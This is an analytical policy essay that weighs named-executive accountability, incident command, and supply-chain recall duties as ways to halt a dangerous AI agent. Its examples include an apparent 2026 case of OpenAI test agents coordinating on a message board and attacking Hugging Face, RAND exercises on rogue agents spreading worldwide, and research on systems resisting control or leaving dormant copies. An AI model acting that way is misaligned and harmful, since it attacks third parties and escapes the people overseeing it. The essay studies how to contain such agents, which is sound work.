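In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling training costs would let too many people build powerful models for licensing to contain the models. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, leaving many products dependent on the same models and exposed to the same flaws. The case of the mid-sized firm supports their second objection, because a regulator that demanded nuclear-level skills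 would exclude most such firms. Their first objection is weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can currently build, but strong for older ones.

A reactor stays in one place, and a country can list every one it has. The UK government's *UK 9th national report* counts 15 existing reactors and two more under construction at one site, and two companies hold all the site licenses. An AI model can run in several countries at once, and a new copy takes hours to set up instead of years. Stopping the pumps at Fukushima would have increased the danger, while stopping an attacking AI agent usually reduces it. An AI duty-holder can therefore follow a simpler rule of halting when in doubt, unless hospitals or other essential services depend on the model.

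AI inspectors would need the backing of an agency with the authority to act. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant, like OpenAI's embedded assessors, cannot halt anything themselves, but the NRC inspectors report to an agency that can order a shutdown. An AI regulator would also need its own current information about the systems. Japan's regulator had the authority in 2011 but relied on old information.

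The nuclear rule also relies on trained people being on duty when something goes wrong. OpenAI's on-call responders, who let the hacking test continue on June 27, are the nearest equivalent, but no outside body tests whether they can recognize a dangerous agent. Reactor operators train in simulators on well-studied failures, while AI responders have few past incidents to learn from. A regulator could start by turning those incidents into exercises, such as giving responders the June alerts and seeing whether they stop the run. It could also require the company to let the responder on duty halt a model even if that breaks a promise of uninterrupted service to customers, just as a senior operator can depart from the terms of a reactor's license.

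## Named accountable executives under the UK Senior Managers Regime

Nuclear law holds one company responsible for each plant, while British financial law also holds named executives responsible for particular parts of a company's business. Parliament chose this approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government spent up to £133 billion rescuing banks but regulators penalized few of the people who had run them.

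### Two excuses

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) describes how senior bankers avoided blame. Most pleaded ignorance, and the commission thought some had chosen to stay ignorant because they knew they would not be punished for what they could not see. Those who could not plead ignorance argued that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was at fault. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

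The second excuse resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the bankers used it after the event. It could also affect behavior beforehand, because an executive who expects to share the blame has less reason to object to a risky plan.

Regulators already approved people for senior posts, but in practice nobody had given those people meaningful responsibilities. The commission wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or letting a committee decide.

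### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began at banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

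Before someone takes a senior management role, the firm must assess whether that person is fit for it and obtain a regulator's approval. A statement of responsibilities sets out what the person will answer for. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how its senior managers' duties fit together and should reveal any task that nobody owns. Every year, the firm itself certifies the fitness of less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers.

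Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. When the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can penalize the manager responsible for that activity if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. A manager who learns of an ongoing breach therefore has a personal reason to end it.

The commission wanted to go further and make senior managers prove that they had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament enacted this reversed burden of proof in 2013 but replaced it in 2016, before regulators had used it. The regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The 2013 rule would have made enforcement easier, but it would also have given managers more reason to document everything they did.

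### A supplier's letter

The case of Carlos Abarca shows what regulators expect of an executive who depends on another company. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018, TSB moved its accounts from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a system built by SABIS, the technology arm of its new owner, Sabadell. Abarca was responsible for the move and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and he had previously headed SABIS's Spanish company. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work.

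TSB had first planned to move in November 2017, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the events of the following April:

| Date in April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Three of SABIS's four most critical suppliers confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, although some tests are unfinished |
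| 10 | The fourth supplier confirms; TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 17 | SABIS's remaining tests finish; Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon" |
| 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo that recommends going ahead |
| 20–22 | TSB moves its customers, and its services start failing almost immediately |

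TSB had practically no way to return to the Lloyds system after the move, so the decision to go ahead was its last good chance to stop. The failures that followed disrupted all 550 branches and affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

The PRA found that SABIS's letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly forecasts rather than reports of completed work. All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned them, and he did not ask SABIS for an updated letter before the board decided. He also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services it had moved early, such as cash machines and the mobile app. The suppliers' contracts met the regulator's rules, but that did not excuse this failure.

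The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of a year's income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The two regulators had already jointly fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

TSB's board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its suppliers. TSB's senior executives had each attested that their own department was ready. Their attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter, so the directors could not see how little it established. Naming Abarca as the person responsible did not prevent these failures, but it allowed the regulator to hold him to account five years later.

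An executive may still use a supplier's assurance, but has to find out what supports it. A bank that buys an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's hosted model, is in much the same position as TSB was. A letter from the software firm saying the developer considers the model safe would not be enough. The bank's executive would need to know which tests the developer had finished, what the results were and whether the software firm had examined them. If the developer would not share the results, the executive could keep the agent away from customers' money, or at least make sure the bank could disconnect it without help.

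The case concerned preparations for a launch, so it is weaker evidence of how a regulator would judge an executive who hesitated for an hour during an attack.

### What the regime has achieved

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, most firms reported that the regime had improved behavior. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its rules do not work.

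Enforcement has been rare. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime and completed one successful action. The FCA fined 18 individuals in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 13 the year before, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*, but these more recent figures include people who are not senior managers. The low number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators struggle to prove it. To tell which, researchers would have to compare misconduct at similar firms with and without the regime.

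The best-documented criticism is about paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 consultation responses, most from financial firms and their trade associations. Some large firms reported doing thousands of fitness assessments a year, and several respondents thought the resulting certificate had become a formality. Firms also had to update statements of responsibilities for changes as small as temporary cover. Some said personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans.

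These firms would save money under lighter rules, so they have a reason to complain. But most of their complaints were about the administration around the regime, and few objected to making individuals responsible. Some warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave no one responsible for some risks.

The government and regulators aim to halve the regime's burden. The first rule changes took effect in April 2026 and included changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). A bill now before Parliament would remove the certification scheme and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute, according to Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation*. The regulators could then write simpler versions into their own rules. The Treasury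 also plans to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval, though the people appointed would have the same duties. In July, Simmons & Simmons expected the bill to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026).

### Who answers for AI in a bank

Britain has no separate AI law for banks, so the executive responsible for an area of business also answers for the AI used in it. In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were doing too little about AI's risks and asked the FCA to clarify how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI.

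In April, the Bank of England denied that it was waiting to see what happened, and the FCA defended its approach by pointing to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

In July the FCA published a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, of how AI could change retail finance. The Mills Review divides AI autonomy into five stages. It found the existing regime robust for the first three, called Operator, Collaborator and Consultant. In the last two, Approver and Observer, a person mostly signs off what the AI does or watches it. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review foresaw a possible accountability gap at these stages because the systems are harder to understand and can change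 over time. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent to the review wanted a different model of accountability.

Reasonable steps for an executive in charge of a highly autonomous system would presumably include making sure that whoever monitors it can stop it and knows when to do so. The FCA has not yet settled this. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI, and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

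### Cloud hosts as critical third parties

A bank executive cannot inspect Amazon's data centers as thoroughly as the bank's own. Parliament therefore gave the regulators separate powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury decides which companies qualify. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four: the British or European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on July 13, 2026.

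These hosts must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. They must also give the regulators a central point of contact, but their executives do not become senior managers under the banking regime. If a host breaks the rules, the regulators can discipline the company but cannot fine the contact.

These duties are mainly meant to keep services running. A host that cut off a bank's AI agent might prevent a theft, but it would also interrupt a service it is supposed to protect. The regulators can direct a designated host to take or not take a particular action to advance their objectives. They could perhaps use this power to order a host to disconnect an agent that was endangering banks, but Parliament did not design it for that.

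The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate major AI providers as well as cloud hosts by the end of 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the first four companies designated. If a bank uses one of their models, an executive at the bank answers to the regulators, but nobody at the developer does.

### Named officers at AI developers

California's vetoed SB 1047 would similarly have required an AI developer to designate senior personnel to ensure that staff followed its safety protocol. The bill did not provide for a regulator to approve these designations.

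The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed, and commits developers that sign it to dividing responsibility for severe risks among several parts of the company. A board committee oversees how the company manages these risks, and executives who run activities such as research are responsible for the risks those activities create. Someone outside those activities, such as a chief risk officer, monitors and supports the executives, and an internal auditor or similar reviewer checks that the arrangements work.

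Banks use a similar division, known as the "three lines of defence". The 2013 commission found that it had blurred responsibilities and given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". TSB used it too, and its risk and audit departments both gave opinions in the memo that recommended the move. Separate reviewers are still useful, since an executive with a launch date to meet may overlook a problem. But a developer also needs to record which of these people, acting alone, can stop a model, and the code does not require that.

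Some developers' own policies specify who makes final decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on risk reports with the chief executive. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone they choose makes final decisions on releases.

| Arrangement | Person responsible | Who approves the appointment | Who can penalize the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK banking regime | A senior manager for each area | Usually a regulator | Regulators, by a fine or a ban |
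| EU code of practice | Executives and others the developer chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | The company |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Chief executive or a delegate | The company | The company |

Officers at AI developers have real authority, but they answer to the company whose product they might have to stop. A regime like the UK's Senior Managers Regime for banks would let an outside body penalize them personally.

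Naming an accountable executive would probably have helped most at OpenAI before the July attack, when the May warning about the message board did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests. There is no sign that those leaders had avoided finding out, but an executive personally answerable for containing test agents would have had a strong reason to make sure such warnings reached them. On June 27, when on-call staff let a test continue, the executive would probably have been asleep or busy elsewhere. The staff would have needed written authority to halt the test on the executive's behalf and instructions on when to use that authority.

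### Paperwork and needless halts

Executives who fear a penalty may collect documents that protect them without making anyone safer. TSB's memo ran to 972 pages but left out the letter that the most important assurance relied on. A shorter record would be more useful at an AI developer. It could list, for each serious alert, who decided whether to halt the model, when, and on what evidence. This would take minutes to write, and investigators could use it to judge the decision.

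Personal liability could also make executives halt too readily, depending on what they would lose by halting. Suppose an executive would forfeit a £200,000 bonus by delaying a launch and sees a 20% chance that going ahead will lead to a fine like Abarca's. The expected fine is only about £16,000, so the executive still has a financial reason to launch. A ban from the industry would be a much stronger deterrent. An executive deciding whether to suspend a running model overnight may have the opposite incentive, because customers would bear most of the losses from a mistaken halt, while the executive would be penalised for missing a danger.

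British banks have some protection against this, since regulators also expect them to keep important services available. An executive who shut down payments without good reason could also be held to account. AI developers have no general duty to keep their models available to the hospitals and businesses that depend on them. A law that made their executives liable for failing to halt a model would therefore need to protect reasonable decisions both to halt it and to keep it running. Regulators could use the PRA's test in Abarca's case, whether his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses", if they judged the decision by what the executive knew at the time.

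### One name in each firm

Suppose a bank's AI agent starts sending customers' money to the wrong accounts at night. The bank, the software firm, the developer and the cloud host each have a named executive who can halt part of the system. Each executive has a personal reason to act and knows whom to call at the other firms. But all four could still wait, because each may reasonably think another is better placed to stop the agent. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* notes that the FCA sees accountability becoming more complex as it spreads across firms, their senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers.

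The PRA's outsourcing rules made TSB responsible for supervising the work it had handed to SABIS, even though both companies belonged to the same group. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a specific person at TSB then had to make sure the bank did so.

An AI law would also need to specify which company must act and who is responsible within it. It could require the bank to suspend its own agent first, and the developer to act if the same fault appeared at several customers or the bank did not respond within a set time. Each company could then write its part into one executive's statement of responsibilities and name a deputy to cover overnight.

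## Incident command when many organizations must act together

Even if a bank, a software firm, a developer and a cloud host each have someone ready to halt a failing AI agent, those four people can get in one another's way. After California's fire services had this problem in 1970, they developed the Incident Command System, which emergency services across the United States now use.

### The fires of 1970

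In the 13 days from September 22, 1970, 17 large wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 buildings. The fire services did not wait for one another, and *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) describes their cooperation as sound. But nobody had an up-to-date picture of all the fires, so the services sometimes could not set sensible priorities for scarce engines and crews. Heavy traffic on many radio frequencies made it hard for units to reach each other, and the agencies used different terms and procedures. Too many people also reported to a single supervisor, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*.

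Seven agencies worked with researchers on a common system. They agreed on terms and procedures in 1976, used parts of the system on wildfires in 1978 and had a version for national use by 1982, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. It took 12 years, even though the agencies did similar work and had been through the same disaster.

### One commander and one chain of orders

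Each incident has only one command organization, however many agencies take part. An incident commander sets the objectives, and sections under the commander handle planning, field operations, logistics and finance. On a small fire, one person may do all of this. The commander adds positions as the fire grows and removes them as it shrinks.

Under incident command, each person takes orders from only one supervisor, so a firefighter never has to choose between two chiefs. *Lesson 3*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives five people per supervisor as a guideline. At that ratio, a commander can direct 155 people through three levels of staff (5 + 25 + 125). Agencies also need common terms so that a commander who asks another agency for an engine knows what will arrive.

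By convention, the first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone formally takes over. This helps with the volunteer's dilemma, because the order of arrival settles who acts. When command changes hands, the new commander must receive a briefing and everyone at the incident must be told.

### Unified command

A fire that crosses a county line may have two chiefs, each with legal authority on one side. Under unified command, they work from one command post and agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief carries out. Neither gives up any authority, so a unified command can't force a member to act unless some other law settles who prevails.

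### BP and the Coast Guard in one structure

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil then escaped from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. US law lets the federal government direct the response to such a spill, makes the responsible company pay for it, and sets penalties for disobeying federal orders. The Coast Guard led a unified command that included BP and the affected states, and BP employees worked beside Coast Guard officers at the command posts.

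*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, examined who had actually made the decisions. The Coast Guard directed the cleanup on the surface. BP made most of the early decisions at the well, a mile down, because neither the Coast Guard nor the drilling regulator had the expertise to judge the company's plans. This changed over several weeks as the energy secretary, Steven Chu, brought in government scientists who could challenge BP's engineers. After BP closed a new cap on July 15, the government decided from day to day whether it could stay shut, because rising pressure might rupture the well below the seabed.

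Many people on the coast thought BP was in charge of everything, partly because they saw its staff beside the Coast Guard's. State and local officials were used to leading hurricane responses with the federal government supporting them, but the law on oil spills reverses those roles. Many of these officials rejected the existing spill plans and set up their own arrangements.

Political pressure also influenced the response. Local leaders competed for boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, and the commission found that the Coast Guard placed some of it where it would satisfy politicians rather than where it would do the most good. Louisiana's governor demanded artificial sand barriers offshore. Thad Allen, the national incident commander, approved some of them despite experts' doubts, and BP paid for them. The commission's staff estimated that the sand barriers caught about 1,000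 barrels of oil, out of nearly five million that escaped.

A government commander facing a runaway AI model would probably depend on the developer's engineers, as the Coast Guard depended on BP's. Outside assessors who already knew the developer's systems could do the job of Chu's scientists without taking weeks to prepare. The command would also need to tell the public early who was giving the orders, particularly if only the developer's staff could explain the problem.

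### Organizations that have not trained together

Chase warned that the system would work only if agencies used it every day, even on small fires. Otherwise, staff would have to switch procedures in the middle of a growing emergency. Later research supports this. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters and found that the system worked best among responders who belonged to the same professional community and were doing familiar work, and less well when groups without those ties had to improvise together. A 2016 literature review by Jessica Jensen and Steven Thompson found too little research to establish how effective the system is overall.

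Technology companies have some practice with incident command. Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* bases its procedure for handling outages on the Incident Command System. An engineer at a cloud host may therefore know what an incident commander does, but may never have taken an order from one at another company.

### A coalition that could compel nobody

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to take control of the computers.

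Microsoft, security researchers and organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names first. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com and country domains. The group then had to persuade registries around the world to help, and nearly all did.

In its 2011 review, *Lessons Learned*, the group called this blocking its greatest success and the cleanup of infected computers its greatest failure. About a hundred registries could do the blocking, but the cleanup depended on millions of owners whom the group could not reach or compel. Some members also complained that the US government had contributed very little.

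No government had the authority to order all those registries to cooperate, but a voluntary group could persuade them. A similar group could ask cloud hosts in many countries to look for copies of an escaped agent. But a single unwilling host might keep the agent running, just as a single unblocked domain name might have let Conficker's creators back in. The working group also had weeks to persuade the registries, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

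### The US plan for major cyber incidents

PPD-41, a presidential directive from July 2016, divides the federal response to a significant cyber incident among three agencies. The Justice Department, working mainly through the FBI, investigates and disrupts the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The three form a Unified Coordination Group and may invite companies to join.

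Despite its name, the group is weaker than a unified command at an oil spill. It coordinates agencies that each keep their own chain of command, and a company that joins does not have to follow its instructions. The Coast Guard could give BP an order, but the group would have to persuade a developer or ask one of the group's members to use some other legal power.

### Rehearsals for a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organization RAND held in 2025 on an attack by uncontrolled AI agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had carried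 out the attack on their own and were spreading worldwide.

The participants' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. They considered the attack an act of war if China had launched it, but wanted China's help with containment if an AI agent had acted alone. They could not prepare for both possibilities, but they found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

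Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted to shut down infected systems, but they thought the government's ability to do this was poor. They were also unsure how to coordinate with the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run such systems. They thought the United States had not worked out a response plan or built the means to carry one out. The participants came from government, universities and research organizations, so the exercises could not test whether a developer or cloud host would follow instructions.

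*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are also no working criteria for when one country should involve others.

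Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses for accidents and for systems that resist control. If AI agents drive one another out of control by accident, automatic circuit breakers should cut the connections between them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system actively resists control, officials should authorize a series of increasingly severe measures. A commander matters more in the second case, because someone has to judge how far to escalate as the system adapts. Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment before the threat is gone, since a system might leave dormant copies on other devices.

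### Who would command

China has gone furthest in putting AI into its national emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommend that companies prepare, monitor, respond and then review what they did. But these are only guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures against AI catastrophes underdeveloped.

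They compare China's approach with the EU's code of practice and the laws in California and New York. The code and the two state laws rely on developers' own safety policies and on reports. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU code requires a report within five days. None of the three names a person to command the response.

In February 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked how the government coordinates its preparations for losing control of an AI system. The reply described research programs but named no coordinating body (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The technology department's register of AI risks does include loss of control, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A think tank has proposed letting the government direct AI companies' actions during a crisis, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

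The United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. If such a system caused a significant cyber incident, the 2016 directive would apply. Halting the attacking model would fit best with the FBI's task of disrupting attackers, but if the company refused, the FBI would need a court order or another agency's legal power. CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with industry. Developers and cloud hosts contributed to the playbook, but it covers voluntary information sharing, and neither it nor the directive commits them to obey a commander.

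The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in November 2026 and found that cross-border exercises were among the clearest gaps. Incident command works poorly among strangers, so this gap is a serious weakness in responding to an agent that may run in several countries at once.

### An agreement made before the emergency

Companies could agree on a command structure by contract without waiting for a new law. In the earlier example, a delivery company's agent attacks a hospital at 2:00 a.m., and the cloud host's staff notice the traffic ten minutes later. The fire services' rules could work as follows:

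| Rule | At a fire | During the agent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive commands | The first qualified officer takes charge | The host's duty engineer opens the incident and takes charge |
| One supervisor each | A crew obeys one chief | The developer's engineers take orders only from their own duty manager, who answers to the commander |
| Common terms | An engine means the same thing to every agency | "Halted" always specifies what has stopped: the model, the agent's program or its credentials |
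| Explicit transfer | The new chief gets a briefing and everyone hears of the change | The developer takes over at a stated time, once its staff understand the fault |

Common terms would be especially useful here. A developer might report that it has stopped the agent when it has stopped only the model's output. The host might then leave the agent's server running because it thinks the attack is over.

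The contract would also have to make the commander's orders binding. Each company could agree to halt its part of the system for up to four hours when ordered, and to dispute the order afterward. The short limit would matter most when the commander worked for a competitor. If a company broke the agreement, a government with the legal power to order a halt could still do so.

### Who raises the alarm

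Incident command starts only when someone declares an incident. Nobody thought there was an emergency on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue, so incident command would not have helped.

The response to the SolarWinds breach of 2020 had the same weakness. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the breach that December after finding intruders in its own network. US agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group within days, but the updates had been going out since March.

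Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an AI incident may be spread among developers, cloud providers and other companies, so no single company can see them all. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An alarm system therefore has to accept reports from customers and victims as well as from developers.

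Once someone reports an incident, a shared command can help find its source. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. A standing group could have asked every major developer that day to check its network for connections to the affected servers. OpenAI might then have found its agents before the alert on July 19.

Declaring an incident should also be easy, even before anyone is sure how serious it is, because people act sooner when doing so has few consequences for them. A fire command can begin with one person and add people only if the fire grows. An AI incident could begin with one engineer opening a shared record and calling the other companies' duty staff. If the traffic turned out to be an authorized security test, the engineer could close the record a few minutes later without having halted anything.

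## Recall duties shared by manufacturers, importers and distributors

Incident command puts one person in charge during an emergency, whereas product safety law gives each company that makes, imports or sells a dangerous product its own duty to act. A company generally cannot excuse doing nothing by pointing to another company that could have acted.

The volunteer's dilemma shows why this can work. Suppose acting costs a player *c*, and the law imposes a fine *f* on every player who waits, whatever the others do. If *f* is larger than *c*, each player does better by acting, even when certain that the others will act too. A smaller fine also helps, because it effectively lowers the cost of acting to *c* − *f*. However, companies respond to the fine they expect, so a large penalty that regulators rarely impose may not be enough.

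### Duties along the chain in Europe

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) covers most consumer goods other than food and medicines. Under the regulation, a withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching buyers, while a recall aims to get the product back from people who already have it.

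| Company | Before sale | On learning that the product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Analyzes the risks and documents them | Immediately corrects, withdraws or recalls it, and informs consumers and authorities |
| Importer | Checks that the product is safe and the manufacturer's documents exist | Informs the manufacturer, consumers and authorities; takes corrective measures itself if nobody has |
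| Distributor | Checks labels, contact details and instructions | Informs the manufacturer or importer; makes sure that somebody corrects the danger and that authorities know |
| Online marketplace | Collects safety information from sellers | Informs authorities; tells affected buyers about a recall |

The importer's duty does the most to prevent companies from waiting for each other to act, because the importer must step in when the manufacturer does nothing. This helps when the manufacturer is overseas and hard to penalize. The distributor's duty is vaguer. The distributor must "ensure" that corrective measures are taken, but the regulation does not expressly require it to take them itself. It must, however, stop supplying a product that it has reason to think is unsafe.

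Online marketplaces must remove a listing within two working days of an authority's order. The order can also cover identical listings, as long as the marketplace does not have to judge for itself whether they are dangerous.

The regulation handles accidents differently. If a product kills or seriously injures someone, importers and distributors tell the manufacturer, which either notifies the authorities or asks an importer or distributor to do so. This avoids duplicate notices but makes notification depend on the manufacturer. The distributor's separate duty to make sure authorities know about dangerous products is a partial backup.

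### Reporting in the United States

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report hazardous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), even if nobody has been hurt. CPSC guidance gives a company 24 hours to report after it obtains reportable information. A company unsure whether its information is reportable can normally spend up to 10 working days investigating. The detailed rules, in CPSC (2019), also allow about five working days for information to get from an employee who understands its importance to the executive responsible for reporting. A company that used all this time could take just over three weeks to report.

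A company may rely on another's report only if it has "actual knowledge" that the commission has been adequately informed. It cannot just assume so, as a student in the seizure experiment could assume that someone else had already called for help. Reports are confidential, so the commission usually cannot tell a company whether another has reported. The company must ask others in the supply chain or file its own report. Distributors and retailers can report easily, for example by writing to the manufacturer about the hazard and sending the commission a copy.

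The rules also discourage companies from avoiding bad news, because the commission treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed. A similar rule for AI developers might have treated OpenAI as knowing about its agents' message board within about a week of the May warning, even though the leaders who restarted the tests in July had not learned how significant that warning was.

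Reporting a product does not stop its sale. The commission's staff first consider whether the product needs correcting, and many reported products do not. The commission can order a recall only after offering a hearing, though it can ask a court to halt distribution in the meantime. Once it has ordered a recall or agreed on one with a company, federal law prohibits anyone from selling the product. In the United States, companies across the supply chain share the duty to report, but one decision can stop them all from selling the product.

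### Amazon and 400,000 products

Separate duties are of little use if a company can argue that it is not one of the companies the law lists, as Amazon did for five years.

Under the Fulfilled by Amazon program, other companies list goods on Amazon's website, and Amazon stores the goods, takes payment, ships them and handles customer service (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). In 2021 the CPSC brought a case over more than 400,000 items sold this way. The items were faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability standards.

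According to Consumer Reports, Amazon had messaged the original buyers about "potential" safety issues and given them credits to spend on its website. The commission considered this inadequate. The credits gave buyers no reason to return or destroy the products, and the messages did not reach people who had received a product as a gift or bought it secondhand.

The legal dispute was over whether Amazon was a distributor. Amazon described itself as a third-party logistics provider, which the act defines as someone who "solely receives, holds or otherwise transports" a product without owning it, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon Sues CPSC Over Product Recall Liability*. An administrative judge disagreed, and in July 2024 the CPSC unanimously found that Amazon was a distributor and responsible for the recall. Its final order, in January 2025, required Amazon to fully refund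 any buyer who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the product. Amazon also had to submit monthly progress reports for five years, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

Amazon sued in March 2025, objecting in its complaint that the commission had pursued a single company instead of writing a rule for all marketplaces, and that the commission's own acting chairman had admitted the statute was not perfectly clear (Amazon, 2025). The first objection has some merit, since a general rule would also have set out the duties of Amazon's competitors.

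Amazon and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) discussed a settlement from December 2025 into spring 2026, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the commission and dismissed Amazon's suit, the CPSC announced. *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report reposted by Cedar News, describes the order as sealed, so other marketplaces may be unable to read why Amazon lost. Amazon said it had already carried out many of the remedies and was reviewing its options, according to Dow Jones' *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

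Amazon had warned the original buyers, so the delay was less dangerous than five years of doing nothing. But someone who received a faulty carbon monoxide detector as a gift could have relied on it throughout the delay. EU law avoids much of this argument by giving online marketplaces their own duties, whether or not they count as distributors.

### How long companies take to recall a product

The best evidence on whether a company's place in the supply chain affects how quickly it recalls a product comes from toy recalls. *Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) examined 528 US recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. Toy companies announced more than half of them but took much longer than distributors or retailers, according to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*. Retailers are closer to customers and may hear complaints sooner. A toy company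 that announces a design flaw has to admit its own mistake, and recalls for design flaws took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing faults.

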